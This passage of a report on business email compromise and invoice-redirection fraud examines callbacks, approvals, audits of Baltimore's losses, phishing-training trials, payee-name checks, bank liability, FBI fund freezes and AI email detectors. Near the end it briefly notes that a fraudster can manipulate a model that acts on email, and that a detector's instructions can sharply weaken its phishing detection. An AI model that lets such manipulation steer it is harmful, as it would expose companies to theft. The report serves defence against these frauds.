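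The supplier's own systems may also be compromised. Hijacking a mailbox doesn't give a criminal control of the supplier's phones, but many companies run their phones over the internet, and someone with an administrator's login could forward the calls. A more ordinary danger is that the person who answers checks the supplier's email, finds the request the criminal sent from the real account, and confirms it. The caller should ask for someone who would know about a change of bank without looking it up.

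Some thefts bypass the employees who could make a verification call. Coalition's *5 Essential Insights From Our 2026 Cyber Claims Report* (2026) attributes 20 percent of the insurer's funds-transfer fraud cases to false instructions that criminals sent directly to banks. These cases are not BEC in the usual sense, since no employee acts on a deceptive message, but they limit what internal checks on requests can achieve.

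### What the other controls rely on

Under dual approval, one employee enters a change or payment and a second approves it from a separate login. The second person should make the callback, or at least see the record of it, because two people who rely on the same message can make the same mistake.

Software permissions can also ensure that no one can both edit supplier records and pay invoices. This prevents a dishonest clerk from redirecting a payment without help, but it doesn't stop an outsider whose forgery convinces the editor, as in the bracket example.

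The City of Palo Alto's *Report on Electronic Payment Process and Controls* found that the city lacked this separation. Staff with access to payments could also update supplier records, and the city relied on two people authorizing each batch of payments in the bank's online portal. In one of the 25 payments the auditors reviewed, the money went to a different account from the one on the invoice, and nobody noticed during the payment process. The mismatch may have been innocent, and with a sample of 25, the true rate of such mismatches could be anywhere from about 0.1 to 20 percent. But it shows that two people can authorize a payment without comparing the account numbers.

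A waiting period blocks payments to a new account for a set number of days, while the accounting system notifies the contact who was on file before the change so that a supplier that never asked for it can object. The delay is of little use without the notice, because the supplier may not complain until long after the waiting period ends. In Baltimore's 2019 fraud, the supplier complained to the inspector general almost four months after the first diverted payment, far longer than any company would hold an invoice.

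Payment limits restrict how much one person can approve, or how much can go to a new account in its first weeks. They reduce the loss from a successful deception but don't make deception harder. The limit has to apply to the total, since the Arup employee made 15 separate transfers. If Baltimore had capped total payments to a new account at $100,000 in the first month, it could have lost at most that amount in 2025, instead of $803,384. A limit on single payments also gives criminals a figure to stay below. The fake ServiceNow invoices in August 2026 asked for just under $50,000, though nobody has shown that the criminals chose the amount for that reason.

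Finally, a company can forbid executives to waive any of these checks. Even a perfect imitation of the chief executive gives a fraudster only the real one's powers, so a fraudster can tell a clerk to skip the callback only if the chief executive can. The rule works only if executives accept the inconvenience in a real emergency and support a clerk who refuses them. It must also apply to the chief financial officer, who was deceived in the Resilience case.

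### Three losses in Baltimore

Audits are a better guide than surveys to what staff do, because investigators can trace individual payments. Baltimore's inspector general has investigated three cases of invoice redirection since 2019, none of which required AI.

The Baltimore Office of the Inspector General's *Investigative Report Synopsis* (2020) covers the smallest case. On April 30, 2019, an employee processed a form that changed the bank and contact person listed for a supplier. Two payments then went to an account whose only named holder had no connection with the supplier. The synopsis mentions no attempt to reach the supplier before the change. Investigators couldn't immediately tell who had made the change because the audit function in the city's accounting software was switched off.

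The next case should have been easier to stop. CBS News' *OIG Report* recounts that in December 2020, a criminal who had taken over a supplier's mailbox persuaded the city to change the bank account it used to pay the supplier. The receiving bank flagged the first payment as fraudulent and returned it. Two weeks later, the criminal asked the city to use an account at another bank and sent a letter and a voided check showing the account number. Someone claiming to be the supplier's chief financial officer also phoned the finance department, and the city changed the account again and paid.

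Staff did not independently verify the request after that call. They also had no list of who could authorize changes at each supplier, so a clerk who wanted to check might not have known whom to ask for. The caller would have needed a cloned voice only if somebody in the department knew the real officer's voice. A callback would have worked if the criminal controlled only the mailbox.

*Employee lapses led to a $1.5 million theft by a cybercrook* (Reutter, 2025) gives the fullest account of the most recent case. One payables employee accepted the new contact form without confirming the name and email address on it, then accepted a fraudulent voided check. A second employee approved another change of bank account and a third separately ratified it, but neither remembered seeing a voided check. The inspector general found no sign that any of the three had verified the details with the supplier.

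| Case | Account changed or change requested | First payment to the new account | Total sent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | April 30 | May 3 | $62,377.50 |
| 2020 | December 21 | December 22 | Returned by the bank |
| 2021 | January 5 | January 7 | $376,213.10 |
| 2025 | February 19 | February 21 | $1,524,621 |

Each time, the city paid within three days. After the 2025 case, it announced a 48-hour delay on changes to supplier accounts, with several layers of review. The delay would have ended on about the day of the first payment in February, so only the reviews could have helped. The city also planned to email supplier contacts before changing their details. In 2025, that email could have gone to the criminal, who had already replaced the contact, unless the city had kept and used the old address. Reutter's list of new safeguards also includes a restricted editing role, more training and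 daily monitoring, but no callback.

Which written step the staff skipped is harder to establish. The finance director announced the rule on independent verification in 2022, but accounts payable moved from the finance department to the comptroller's office in January 2023, and the city replaced its accounting software. The comptroller's office told investigators that the old system may have included fixes from the earlier cases, but nobody carried them over to the new one, Workday. PYMNTS's *Baltimore Loses Over $803,000 to Fraud Involving Vendor Payments* reports that the inspector general found a lack of internal policies for verifying suppliers.

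The employees may therefore never have received the 2022 rule as a working instruction. That failure differs from a clerk ignoring a known rule to save time, and training the employees would not have fixed it.

The comptroller's office initially said that a Starlink satellite connection had evaded the city's location checks, and the deputy comptroller then said the criminal had very good technology. The inspector general found that Starlink had made no difference to the criminal's access.

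### How often companies make the call

Companies say they almost always have the right procedures. In the AFP survey, finance staff reported which measures against BEC their organizations had introduced and how effective they thought those measures were.

| Measure | Organizations that have introduced it | Rated very effective |
|---|---|---|
| Policy for verifying changes to invoices, bank deposits and contact details | 96% | 58% |
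| Training on fraudulent emails | 96% | 42% |
| Calling an authorized contact on a number from official records | 94% | 63% |
| Senior sign-off above a set amount | 94% | 52% |
| Ban on starting payments from an email or similar message | 91% | 53% |
| Passcode known only to the two parties to a wire transfer | 42% | 52% |

Respondents rated the callback highest and training lowest of these measures. But the 94 percent is the share of organizations that have introduced callbacks, not the share of changes to bank details that staff confirm by phone. Baltimore's finance department could have reported in 2022 that it had introduced callbacks. Since nearly all respondents say they use callbacks, the survey also can't show whether organizations without them lose more.

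Other surveys suggest that practice is less consistent, although their questions differ. NeuGroup, a network for corporate finance executives, cites an older AFP survey in which 53 percent of companies validated payment details verbally, 17 percent relied on banks or other financial vendors, and 16 percent used an outside service. These shares add up to less than 100 percent, so respondents may have named only their main method. If so, the apparent rise to 94 percent may not be real. In Trustpair's *AI Fraud Outpaces Human Defenses*, 13 percent of companies reported no process for validating suppliers' bank accounts, but Trustpair sells such a process and so has a reason to emphasize the gap.

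A survey by Yooz, which sells accounts payable software, comes closer to measuring behavior. Lagonsin (2026), in *AI fraud fears rise as payment scams hit finance teams*, reports that 49 percent of 750 US finance staff had let through, or nearly let through, an unusual payment request without further checks because they trusted the apparent sender. The figure includes near misses, so it isn't the rate of skipped checks. It does suggest that trust in the apparent sender often tempts people to skip checks, even when checking is their job.

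Yooz also found that among organizations with a known fraud attempt, 42 percent of those with mostly manual payables work lost money, compared with 30 percent of those with highly automated work and 22 percent of those that mixed the two. The lower rate for mixed processes suggests that automation itself isn't the main protection. But companies with different processes probably also differ in size and in the attacks they face, which could also explain the different loss rates.

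### What insurers can and can't tell us

Insurers often ask customers about their procedures, so they should know more about what works. Resilience says that callbacks, dual sign-off, and better training and testing stop losses from phishing, social engineering and transfer fraud. Its figures show that the share of insured losses from these causes rose from 17.7 percent in the first half of 2024 to 85.3 percent in the first half of 2026, but not how much less the companies with callbacks lost.

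The increase is also weak evidence about redirected payments, because transfer fraud made up only 9.2 percent of Resilience's losses in the first half of 2026, about a ninth of the 85.3 percent. Its share had risen from 2.9 percent two years earlier, while the number of transfer fraud claims fell. Resilience attributes this to criminals using AI to pursue fewer but larger payments, but better checks on routine payments or a few unusually large losses could produce the same pattern.

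Some insurers require policyholders to confirm changes of bank details as a condition of coverage. DeField, Weeks and Moore (2026), in *What to Know About Cyber-Enabled Fraud and How Insurance Can Help*, warn that a policyholder that doesn't do this by a separate call or email may lose its coverage. This suggests that insurers think confirmation reduces losses, though the condition also gives them grounds to reject claims. Email confirmation is unreliable if the criminal controls the supplier's mailbox.

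Insurance is a poor substitute for the check. DeField and colleagues say that insurers often cap coverage for this kind of fraud at $250,000 or less, which is under a third of Baltimore's unrecovered loss in 2025. In one example they give, a policy covers up to $100,000 of fraudulent transfers, but only after the company has borne $1 million of covered loss.

There seems to be no controlled trial of callbacks, and no published comparison of losses at similar companies with and without them. The case for callbacks rests on how the procedure works and on frauds that a call would have exposed. An insurer could provide better evidence by recording what share of bank-detail changes had a documented call, for every customer rather than only those that file claims.

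### Training people to notice fakes

Training has been tested far more thoroughly than callbacks. The strongest trial, *Understanding the Efficacy of Phishing Training in Practice* (Ho, Mirian and colleagues, 2025), studied 19,789 employees of UC San Diego Health, a large medical center. The organization randomly assigned employees to a control group or to one of four kinds of training, and over eight months in 2023 it sent them one simulated phishing email a month, drawn from a set of ten. Employees in the control group who clicked saw an ordinary error page, while those in the training groups who clicked saw a lesson on avoiding phishing.

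On average, trained employees clicked 1.7 percentage points less often than the control group. After adjusting for the emails and other differences, Ho and colleagues estimated that training reduced the odds of clicking by 9.5 percent. The choice of email mattered far more, as 1.8 percent of recipients clicked on one about an Outlook password and 30.8 percent on one about vacation policy. By the eighth month, 56 percent of employees had clicked at least once.

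The effect was small partly because people hardly looked at the training. More than half of the sessions ended within ten seconds, and employees completed only 24 percent of them. Those who finished an interactive lesson had 19 percent lower odds of clicking later than those who started one but didn't finish, though they may simply have been more careful people. The annual security course didn't seem to help either, since employees who had completed it within the past month clicked about as often as those who hadn't taken it for over a year.

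Earlier trials of training had also been discouraging. In *Phishing in Organizations* (2021), 801 people offered voluntary training after a click went on to click on two or more emails, compared with 647 in the group without training. *Content, Nudges and Incentives* (Lain, 2024) found that training helps mainly by periodically reminding employees of the threat, since they rarely read the material. If so, a short reminder where staff change bank details might work as well.

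*Sustaining Cyber Awareness* (2025) is much more positive. It followed more than 1,300 employees at 20 companies for a year and found that the success rate of simulated phishing nearly halved within six months. Employees who failed a test and completed the follow-up training were 70 percent less likely to repeat unsafe actions. But a falling click rate doesn't prove that training worked. Later emails may have been easier to spot, and many people who click once wouldn't click the next time anyway. In the 17 campaigns that Hydari and colleagues analyzed, about 80 percent of those who clicked in one campaign did not click in their next one.

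In Hydari and colleagues' 2026 study, lessons that appealed to emotion, offered simple rules of thumb or urged people to report suspicious emails largely eliminated the tendency to click again. Lessons that marked up the warning signs in the email slightly increased it. This hints that telling people what to do works better than teaching them to spot flaws. But the university didn't randomly assign the lessons, and the campaigns ended in February 2020, well before criminals had today's language models.

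Even if the San Diego result carried over fully to payment fraud, training would reduce the share of employees who believe a forged request by only about a tenth. A callback that caught half of the believed requests would stop five times as many. The comparison is rough because these trials again measured clicks, and because they trained people to recognize deception. A more useful trial for payables offices would teach staff to make the callback and then count how often they made it.

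### Imitating the check

The objection to relying on procedures is that criminals can imitate a check as they can any other routine. Baltimore's staff asked for a voided check, which looked like verification but came from the person who wanted the change. The 2021 call from the supposed finance chief resembled a callback, except that the person who needed to be verified placed it. SecurityInfoWatch's *Trustmi Identifies Two Emerging Payment Fraud Threats in First Half of 2026* (2026) describes techniques that rely on fabricated approvals and fake documentation, though Trustmi, a payment security company, has a commercial interest in the threat.

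New checks can have the same weakness. AFP's *From BEC to Deepfakes, Payments Fraud Is Only Getting More Sophisticated* (2026) describes a company that received a deepfaked payment request over Slack, a workplace messaging service, and then required new suppliers to confirm their bank details on a recorded video call. AFP lists recorded video among the methods that are harder to fake, but this seems optimistic because the company has never met a new supplier's staff, and a criminal could appear under a false name without a deepfake. The recording might help investigators later, but calling a number from an independent source would do more to prevent the theft.

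A genuine check can also fail if someone acts before it is complete. In another incident from the AFP survey, a scammer took over a supplier's mailbox and sent false invoices, which passed every normal approval step. The scammer also asked for a change of bank account, and the company's process allowed someone to enter it before the treasury department had confirmed it.

These examples are a strong argument against checks that accept evidence from the person making the request, but a much weaker one against callbacks, which a criminal can't pass with a better document or voice. A few fixed rules also suit what employees can do. In the AFP survey, only 6 percent of respondents reported a confirmed deepfake incident, but 40 percent weren't sure whether they had had one. People who can't tell afterwards whether a call was fake can hardly be expected to tell during it, but they can follow a rule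 to hang up and dial the number on file.

The case for fixed rules is weaker in a real emergency or a one-off acquisition, where the recipient is new and the company may have no number on file. Staff have to find a trustworthy number for the lawyer or seller, for example through the company's legal department, and some will feel pressure to make an exception. The rule also has to survive a change of software or a reorganization, and Baltimore's rule did not.

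### What the check costs

Exceptions are tempting partly because checks take time. Suppose a callback takes half an hour, including unanswered calls and paperwork. At the average US wage of $34.55 an hour that Heiding and colleagues used, it costs about $17. The call is worth making if

q × p × k × L > c

where q is the share of requests that are forged, p the chance that the company would otherwise pay a forged one, k the share of those frauds that the call stops, L the loss and c the cost of the call.

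In an invented example, one request in 500 is forged, the company would pay one forgery in ten, and a callback stops nine in ten of those frauds. A callback then saves more than it costs if the likely loss is above about $96,000. If AI doubles the chance that the company pays a forgery, the threshold falls to $48,000, so callbacks become worthwhile for smaller payments as forgeries improve. They are also worthwhile for smaller payments if the company would keep paying the false account until the supplier complains, because the loss then includes several invoices.

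Delaying a payment can cost more than the staff time spent on a callback. If a supplier borrows at 8 percent a year, a ten-day hold on a $50,000 payment costs it about $110 in interest, more than six times the cost of the call. Companies therefore have a reason to call back on every change but keep long holds for large payments or for changes that staff can't confirm. The cost of delay also helps explain why purchasing staff and suppliers press for exceptions, especially when nearly every request is genuine.

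Managers can check with fairly little work whether staff still make the calls. An auditor can pick 25 recent changes to suppliers' bank details at random, look for a record of each call, and confirm a few of the calls with the suppliers. If staff skip one call in ten, the sample has about a 93 percent chance of including at least one skipped call. If they skip one in 50, the chance is only about 40 percent, so a company that wants to catch occasional lapses needs a larger sample or software that blocks the change until someone records the call.

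## Whether banks can stop or recover the payment

A bank receives the payment instruction, not the forged email, and can check the instruction against facts that good writing can't alter, such as the name on the receiving account, the account's age, and whether another victim has reported the account. Even if a language model doubled the number of clerks who believe a forged request, it wouldn't affect these checks. The model can still matter indirectly, because the bank often shows its warning to the same clerk who believed the email.

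### What a payee-name check compares

Banks have traditionally routed transfers by account number alone, so a payment addressed to a supplier could go to a stranger's personal account. A payee-name check compares the name on the payment with the name on the account before the money is sent.

Since October 9, 2025, banks in the euro area have had to offer one, called Verification of Payee. Suppose a clerk at the bracket manufacturer enters a new account for a supplier called Norbury Fixings. As Banco de España's *New Verification of Payee service launches for free on 9 October 2025* (2025) explains, the manufacturer's bank asks the bank that holds the account whether the name fits, and gets one of four answers:

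- Match: the account belongs to Norbury Fixings.
- Close match: the name is slightly different, perhaps "Norbury Fixing", and the clerk sees the name on the account.
- No match: the account belongs to someone else, whose name the clerk doesn't see.
- Verification not possible: the other bank can't answer.

The check doesn't block the transfer, so the clerk then decides whether to pay. Britain's version, Confirmation of Payee, works similarly. It also compares the type of account, according to Bird & Bird's *The PSR expands Confirmation of Payee requirements that aim to reduce fraud*, so it can reveal that a supposed company account is a personal one.

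For invoice redirection, the check is most useful when the fraudster directs the payment to a money mule's personal account, which should return "no match" however convincing the email was. But companies often pay suppliers in batches, and EU rules let business customers opt out of the check for those payments. In Britain, one respondent to a 2022 consultation said customers were losing significant sums through bulk payment files and wanted the rules to cover such files. A company that pays in batches can instead run the check when someone changes a supplier's record, well before the payment run.

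### Results so far

Britain has the longest official record. Its six largest banking groups had widely introduced the check by July 2020, and it now covers more than 99 percent of UK payments, according to the Payment Systems Regulator, which mandated it.

The Payment Systems Regulator's *Extending Confirmation of Payee coverage* (2022) compared banks that had adopted the check with banks that had not. Scams of the types that the check could plausibly stop had fallen at the banks using it, relative to the others. The regulator called this "some evidence" of an effect, but warned that it was hard to separate from the effects of other changes in fraud controls.

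Another weakness of the comparison is that some criminals had moved to banks without the check. If a gang moves its mule account to another bank, fraud falls at the first bank and rises at the second, and victims lose as much as before. The regulator cited this shift as a reason to extend the check to about 400 more banks and payment firms. It estimated that the extension would cost about £20 million a year and prevent £6.5 million to £19 million of fraud a year, a range it considered conservative.

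The check also helps to reduce mistaken payments, where the payer enters the wrong account number. The regulator found that these fell as banks introduced the check. It valued this benefit of the extension at about £2 million a year, which may be too high because some recipients promptly return the money.

Losses to scams that redirect a payment, including invoice redirection and executive impersonation, appear to have fallen since 2020, but the figures don't show how much the check contributed. Payment Expert (2026) reports that these scams fell from more than half of authorized-payment fraud losses in 2020 to less than a quarter in 2025. Growth in other scams explains part of this drop, but UK Finance's figures imply that the amount lost to redirection also fell, from about £220 million to £139 million. However, these losses first rose to about £284 million in 2021, the check's first full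 year.

It is too early to say how the EU check has affected fraud. The European Banking Authority's *Joint EBA-ECB report on payment fraud* (2025) puts payment fraud of all kinds at €4.2 billion in 2024, up from €3.5 billion in 2023, but both years came before the check. Dutch banks began offering a name check in 2017. SurePay credits it with a large fall in invoice fraud, but SurePay sells the service. Australian banks only began introducing theirs in July 2025.

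### Ways past the name check

The simplest way for a fraudster to pass a name check is to open the account in the name the payer expects. Rimasauskas did this more than a decade ago with a Latvian company called Quanta. An account in a slightly different name may produce a "close match", which a busy clerk could easily take for a typing error.

A criminal can also persuade the clerk to type a different name. If the forged email says that a finance company now collects the supplier's invoices, the clerk will enter the finance company's name, and the bank will correctly report a match. A convincing message therefore still helps the criminal, although the check was meant to make it irrelevant. Four payment firms told the Payment Systems Regulator in 2022 that the check was probably becoming less effective because fraudsters were learning to manipulate customers to get around it.

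People also ignore warnings. *Verification of Payee successfully implemented across Luxembourg’s financial sector* (2025), from the country's bankers' association, ABBL, reports results from the first weeks of the EU's payee-name check. Only 60 percent of transfers produced a match, while 19 percent produced a close match and 14 percent no match. Banks couldn't verify the name in the other 7 percent.

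Suppose that one request in 500 to pay a new account is forged, and that every forgery returns "no match", as do 14 percent of genuine requests. In 10,000 requests, the clerk would see the warning for 20 forgeries and about 1,400 genuine requests. With about 70 false alarms for every fraud, most people would soon learn to click past the warning.

The Luxembourg figures cover all transfers, including many to recipients whose names customers had recorded incorrectly, so the "no match" rate should fall as people correct their lists. If accurate supplier names cut that rate to 1 percent of genuine requests, there would be about five false alarms per fraud, few enough to justify a callback each time.

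Cross-border payments are harder to check. Confirmation of Payee covers UK accounts, so it can't verify the name on an account in Hong Kong. ABBL reported difficulties even within Europe, with transfers to countries whose banks were less prepared than Luxembourg's.

### What American banks must now look for

The United States does not require every bank to offer a name check, and has instead asked banks and companies to look for suspicious payments. Nacha, which writes the rules for ACH transfers, introduced new requirements in two stages, in March and June 2026, starting with the largest senders and receivers.

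The rules cover payments obtained under "false pretenses", meaning that someone misrepresented their identity, their authority to act for someone else, or who owns the receiving account. That definition fits both invoice redirection and executive impersonation. Companies that send ACH payments, and their banks, must have risk-based procedures for identifying such payments and must review those procedures at least once a year.

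The receiving bank also has to monitor incoming payments, which is probably the more important change. The sender's bank sees what appears to be a customer paying a familiar supplier, while the receiving bank may see a $50,000 corporate payment arrive in a personal account that opened last month and normally receives wages.

But the rules don't require anyone to examine every payment before it goes out, and they don't move the loss from the deceived company to a bank. They also don't cover wires, which aren't ACH payments and often carry the largest sums. The rules have been in force for less than a year, so there is little basis for judging their effect.

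### Who pays when a business is deceived

In the United States, business payments generally fall under Article 4A of the Uniform Commercial Code, a model law the states have adopted. Under it, a company usually bears the loss from a payment it authorized. The receiving bank may rely on the account number even if the name is wrong, unless it actually knows about the mismatch.

*Studco v. 1st Advantage*, a federal appeals case decided in 2025, shows how hard that standard is to meet. A lower court had awarded about $559,000 to a building-products company that had sent redirected payments to a fraudster's account at a credit union. The credit union's software had flagged the mismatched names, but it produced hundreds or thousands of such alerts a day and nobody reviewed them. The appeals court reversed the award because the credit union did not have actual knowledge of the mismatch. A bank that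 ignores its alerts may therefore be in a better legal position than one that reads them and pays anyway.

In the EU, a bank that pays the account number its customer supplied has generally carried out the payment correctly. Newer rules require a refund if the bank fails to check the payee's name against the account number and the money goes to the wrong account as a result. A company that pays despite a "no match" warning will usually bear the loss.

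Britain gives some victims much stronger protection. Since October 2024, banks have had to reimburse eligible victims of authorized-payment fraud up to £85,000 per claim, with the sending and receiving banks splitting the cost equally. According to Frontier Economics' *Independent Evaluation of APP Scam Policies* (2026), which the Payment Systems Regulator commissioned, the rule covers individuals, charities and microenterprises. Microenterprises have fewer than ten staff, so the rule doesn't cover most companies with an accounts payable department. It also excludes international payments.

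Reimbursement for invoice redirection reflects this unequal protection. In 2025, UK Finance's members returned £9.4 million of the £13.3 million that personal customers lost to it, or 71 percent. They returned £10.6 million of the £28.0 million lost from business and other non-personal accounts, or 38 percent. The gap already existed in 2023, before the mandatory rule, when the shares were 81 and 32 percent.

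Making banks pay for scams seems to make them look harder for fraud. Frontier Economics estimates that the value of authorized-payment scams over Faster Payments, the UK's main instant payment system, was about 21 percent lower after the rule than in 2023, a reduction of £73 million a year. The five firms that had received the most fraud relative to their payments cut their rates by 52 to 94 percent, while the five with the lowest rates cut theirs by at most 23 percent.

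Some of that contrast may be due to chance, because firms with unusually high rates in one period tend to have less extreme rates in the next. But payment firms said in interviews that the rule had led them to strengthen their controls, including those on incoming money. Larger companies are not entitled to a refund, but they may still benefit from these controls if the same mule accounts receive money from deceived businesses.

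Some fraud seems to have moved elsewhere. Frontier Economics estimates that losses from international scams on personal accounts rose from £21 million in 2023 to £60 million in 2025, but it can't say how much of the increase the reimbursement rule caused.

### Freezing the money

After a payment is sent, the victim's bank can ask the receiving bank to return it, but the receiving bank needs a reason to hold its customer's money. The FBI runs a process for this called the Financial Fraud Kill Chain. *Domestic Financial Fraud Kill Chain (D-FFKC) Process* tells victims to contact their own bank first, ask for a recall, and request a letter protecting the receiving bank against claims. It then tells them to file a complaint with IC3 that includes full transaction details.

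If the case meets the FBI's criteria, the FBI's recovery team sends the details to a designated contact at the receiving bank and asks the bank to freeze the money. If the money has already moved to a second account, the team can pursue it there. For transfers abroad, the team works with FinCEN and foreign police.

The FBI's 2025 results are below. The figures for attempted international theft are the total minus the domestic amount.

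| Transfers | Incidents | Attempted theft | Frozen | Share frozen | Average attempt |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Within the US | 3,574 | $833 million | $507 million | 61% | $233,000 |
| International | 326 | $331 million | $172 million | 52% | $1.0 million |
| All | 3,900 | $1,164 million | $679 million | 58% | $298,000 |

The overall share was higher in earlier FBI reports, at 73 percent in 2022, 71 percent in 2023 and 66 percent in 2024. The decline doesn't necessarily mean that BEC money has become harder to freeze, because the mix of cases has changed. The 2022 figure covered only domestic BEC transfers, while the 2025 total includes more technical-support scams and hijacked bank accounts. A criminal who takes over a bank account may send 50 or more payments to different banks at once, leaving the FBI with far more accounts to chase than a single redirected invoice payment would.

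### How Portland kept $6.7 million

The FBI's best-documented recovery of 2025 involved the city of Portland, Oregon. ENR's *How Portland, Ore., Recovered a Stolen $6.7M Payment Meant for MWH-Kiewit* reconstructs the case from court papers. In February 2025, someone posing as an employee of a contractor on the city's water filtration plant asked the city to change the contractor's bank account and attached a letter supposedly from a bank. City staff sent a security challenge to the address on file and refused to make the change when they got no answer.

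The impostor then said something had gone wrong with the city's new supplier system and asked for another password reset link. The city sent it to what looked like the same email address. With that link, the impostor could change the bank account without persuading anyone to approve the change.

On March 21, the city sent a $6.7 million payment that was due to settle on March 25. On the settlement date, JPMorgan Chase, which held the receiving account, warned the city's bank, Wells Fargo, of possible fraud. The city had not noticed the problem until Wells Fargo raised it, according to *City Recovers $6.7 Million From Scam That Targeted the Water Bureau* (Peel, 2025).

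According to the FBI, the receiving bank questioned Portland's payment because the account was already frozen. The FBI had requested the freeze after an earlier victim, the elderly home buyer in Missouri, reported a fraudulent wire to the same account in March. ENR gives another trigger, a March 24 email in which the impostor tried to switch the payment to a different account. Both may have contributed, since a city attorney believed the impostor had learned of an investigation into the first account.

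The receiving account was in the name of a New York law firm. Portland sued the firm but dropped the case after learning that it also appeared to be a victim. The FBI says the account's owner had fallen for an overpayment scam and been told to send $1 million on to Hong Kong. A payee-name check would probably have returned "no match", because a law firm's name looks nothing like a construction venture's.

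The FBI describes the outcome as a recall of the wire in April. *United States Files Forfeiture Action to Recover $6.7 Million in Stolen Funds* (U.S. Attorney's Office, District of Oregon, 2025) says the money was still in the receiving account on April 16, when agents seized $6,748,680 under a warrant. The city got it back in late August. The freeze had to happen within days, but the legal work could take months because the money could no longer be moved.

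### Why speed decides

A freeze works best while the money is still in the first account that receives it, because each onward transfer can involve another bank, perhaps in another country, and cash withdrawals may make the money untraceable. In August 2025, home buyers who had wired more than $449,000 to a fraudster reported it to their bank, but their lawyers could not reach the receiving bank. When the FBI's team made its request, the receiving bank confirmed that the full amount was still there and on hold.

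Money is sometimes recovered later. A Massachusetts union lost $6.4 million to a spoofed email in January 2023, and the Justice Department obtained the forfeiture of about $5.3 million, but it didn't file its complaint until June 2024. A company that needs the money for wages or suppliers may not be able to wait that long.

The 58 percent success rate can't be applied to BEC as a whole, because it covers only cases in which someone noticed the fraud, reported it with usable bank details and met the FBI's criteria. A company that learns of a redirected invoice from its supplier two months later has a much poorer chance of recovering the money, and its case may not be counted in these statistics. Even if all 3,900 incidents had been BEC, they would have made up only 16 percent of the year's BEC complaints, and the $679 million frozen would have equaled about 22 percent of reported BEC losses.

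AI could make recovery harder by delaying discovery of the fraud. A criminal with access to a hijacked mailbox can answer a supplier's payment reminders with plausible excuses, and a language model could do this for many victims at once. No published case documents this, but a company can guard against it with one phone call. After the first payment to a changed account, it can call the supplier on the number it used before the change and ask whether the money arrived.

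## Whether AI helps the defenders as much

Callbacks and bank checks happen after an employee has received a forged request. Automated detection is meant to stop the request earlier, and language models could improve detection just as they have improved forgeries. Heiding and colleagues found that one model recognized nearly all the phishing emails in their test, including those it had written. They think defenders may be able to keep pace but warn that criminals may adopt AI faster.

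A model can read every message a company receives without fatigue, but even a low error rate produces many mistakes across millions of messages. Once the model is allowed to act on email, a fraudster can try to manipulate it as well as the company's employees.

### Detecting fraud without a link or file

BEC emails often contain nothing that an ordinary filter would catch. *High Precision Detection of Business Email Compromise* (Cidon, Gavish and colleagues, 2019) examined 3,000 attacks on customers of the security company Barracuda and found that about 60 percent contained no link.

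The detector BEC-Guard learns from a company's past email which addresses each employee uses. It flags a message as a possible impersonation if an employee's name appears with an unfamiliar address or if the reply address differs from the sender's. It then compares the wording of flagged messages with that of known frauds.

*A Modular and Adaptive System for Business Email Compromise Detection* (Brabec, Šrajer and colleagues, 2023) describes a later system from Cisco that combines more clues. It has more than 90 small detectors, including ones for urgency, risky requests and senders who rarely write to the recipient. Honest colleagues also write urgent emails, so no single clue is enough. The system gives each clue a weight, adds up the weights and flags the email if the total is high enough.

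Writing style is a weaker clue. Cidon and colleagues warned against relying on it too much because criminals already took care to sound convincing. A language model can now also imitate someone's style from a few old emails.

Software can also compare a request with past invoices and the supplier record, which reveals a new account number however well the request is written. A supplier that really has changed banks produces the same mismatch, so staff can use the comparison to decide which requests need a callback, but not which are fraudulent.

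### What the tests measured

Heiding and colleagues tested Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a 2024 model, on 381 emails. It caught 97.25 percent of the phishing emails and raised no false alarms. But only 18 of the emails were legitimate, so the actual false-alarm rate could be as high as about 19 percent.

Claude caught every AI-written email and every one written by a human expert. It missed ten emails, all from a set of 53 everyday phishing emails that the researchers had expected to be easy to catch. GPT-4o caught only 15 percent of the AI-written emails from the experiment on volunteers. Claude often gave the sender's address as a reason for suspicion, but that clue is missing when a criminal writes from a real account.

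Adjei and Ayivor compared several detection methods on 7,990 emails. About half were legitimate messages from the energy company Enron, dating from 2001 and 2002, and the rest were AI-written frauds. DistilBERT, a small language model, caught all 785 frauds in the test portion and wrongly flagged about three of 801 legitimate emails.

A much simpler method based on word counts did almost as well, which suggests that the test was easy. A program could separate the two groups by learning how GPT-4's prose differs from office email from 25 years ago, without learning much about fraud. Another method missed a message of only a few words because it had too little text to analyze, and most BEC still opens with a line about that short.

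The instructions given to a model can matter as much as the choice of model. *The System Prompt Is the Attack Surface* (Litvak, 2026) tested 11 models, each with ten sets of instructions, on 2,000 synthetic emails. GPT-4o mini missed less than 1 percent of phishing emails when its instructions put security first, but 97 percent when they stressed efficiency.

The best instructions caught up to 93.7 percent of phishing emails and wrongly flagged 3.8 percent of legitimate ones. They relied heavily on whether the sender's domain matched the link's, and detection fell by up to half when the attacker registered a matching domain. Every phishing email in the test contained a link, so the results may not apply to BEC emails without links.

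BEC-Guard has the most realistic test, on 200 million emails that real organizations received in 2018. It caught 96.9 percent of the attacks the researchers had identified, with one false alarm per 5.3 million emails. But they assumed every other email was legitimate, so the true detection rate may be lower. The published version also didn't cover hijacked accounts or the impersonation of outsiders such as suppliers. Its results therefore apply to executive impersonation and are weak evidence about invoice redirection.

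### One message in 100,000

Brabec and colleagues estimate that between one in 10,000 and one in 100,000 emails is business email compromise (BEC). At the lower rate, a company that receives a million emails gets ten fraudulent ones. If a detector catches all ten and wrongly flags 1 percent of the rest, it will raise about 10,000 false alarms, and about one alert in a thousand will be a real fraud.

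In general, let π be the share of emails that are fraudulent, d the share of frauds that the detector catches and f its false-alarm rate. Then

share of alerts that are real = π·d / (π·d + (1 − π)·f)

The table applies this formula to the published results, assuming that one email in 100,000 is fraudulent and that each detector performs as it did in its test.

| Detector and test data | Frauds caught | False-alarm rate | False alarms per million emails | Alerts per fraud caught |
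|---|---|---|---|---|
| Language model with the best instructions, synthetic email | 93.7% | 3.8% | 38,000 | 4,060 |
| DistilBERT, AI-written fraud and Enron email | 100% | 0.37% | 3,745 | 376 |
| BEC-Guard, sender check only, company email | 100% | 0.016% | 160 | 17 |
| BEC-Guard, sender and text checks, company email | 96.9% | 0.000019% | 0.2 | 1 |

BEC-Guard does so well because innocent emails rarely have both a suspicious sender and suspicious wording. Claude's result can't go in the table because its false-alarm rate could be anywhere from zero to 19 percent, which is a range from no false alarms to about 190,000.

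Running the model costs less than investigating its false alarms. Heiding and colleagues put the cost of screening at $3 to $9 per 1,000 emails, or $3,000 to $9,000 for a million. Adjei and Ayivor assume that investigating a false alarm costs $25, so DistilBERT's 3,745 false alarms would cost about $93,600. At the average BEC loss of $123,000, investigating them is worth the money only if at least one in 13 of the fraudulent emails would otherwise have led to a loss.

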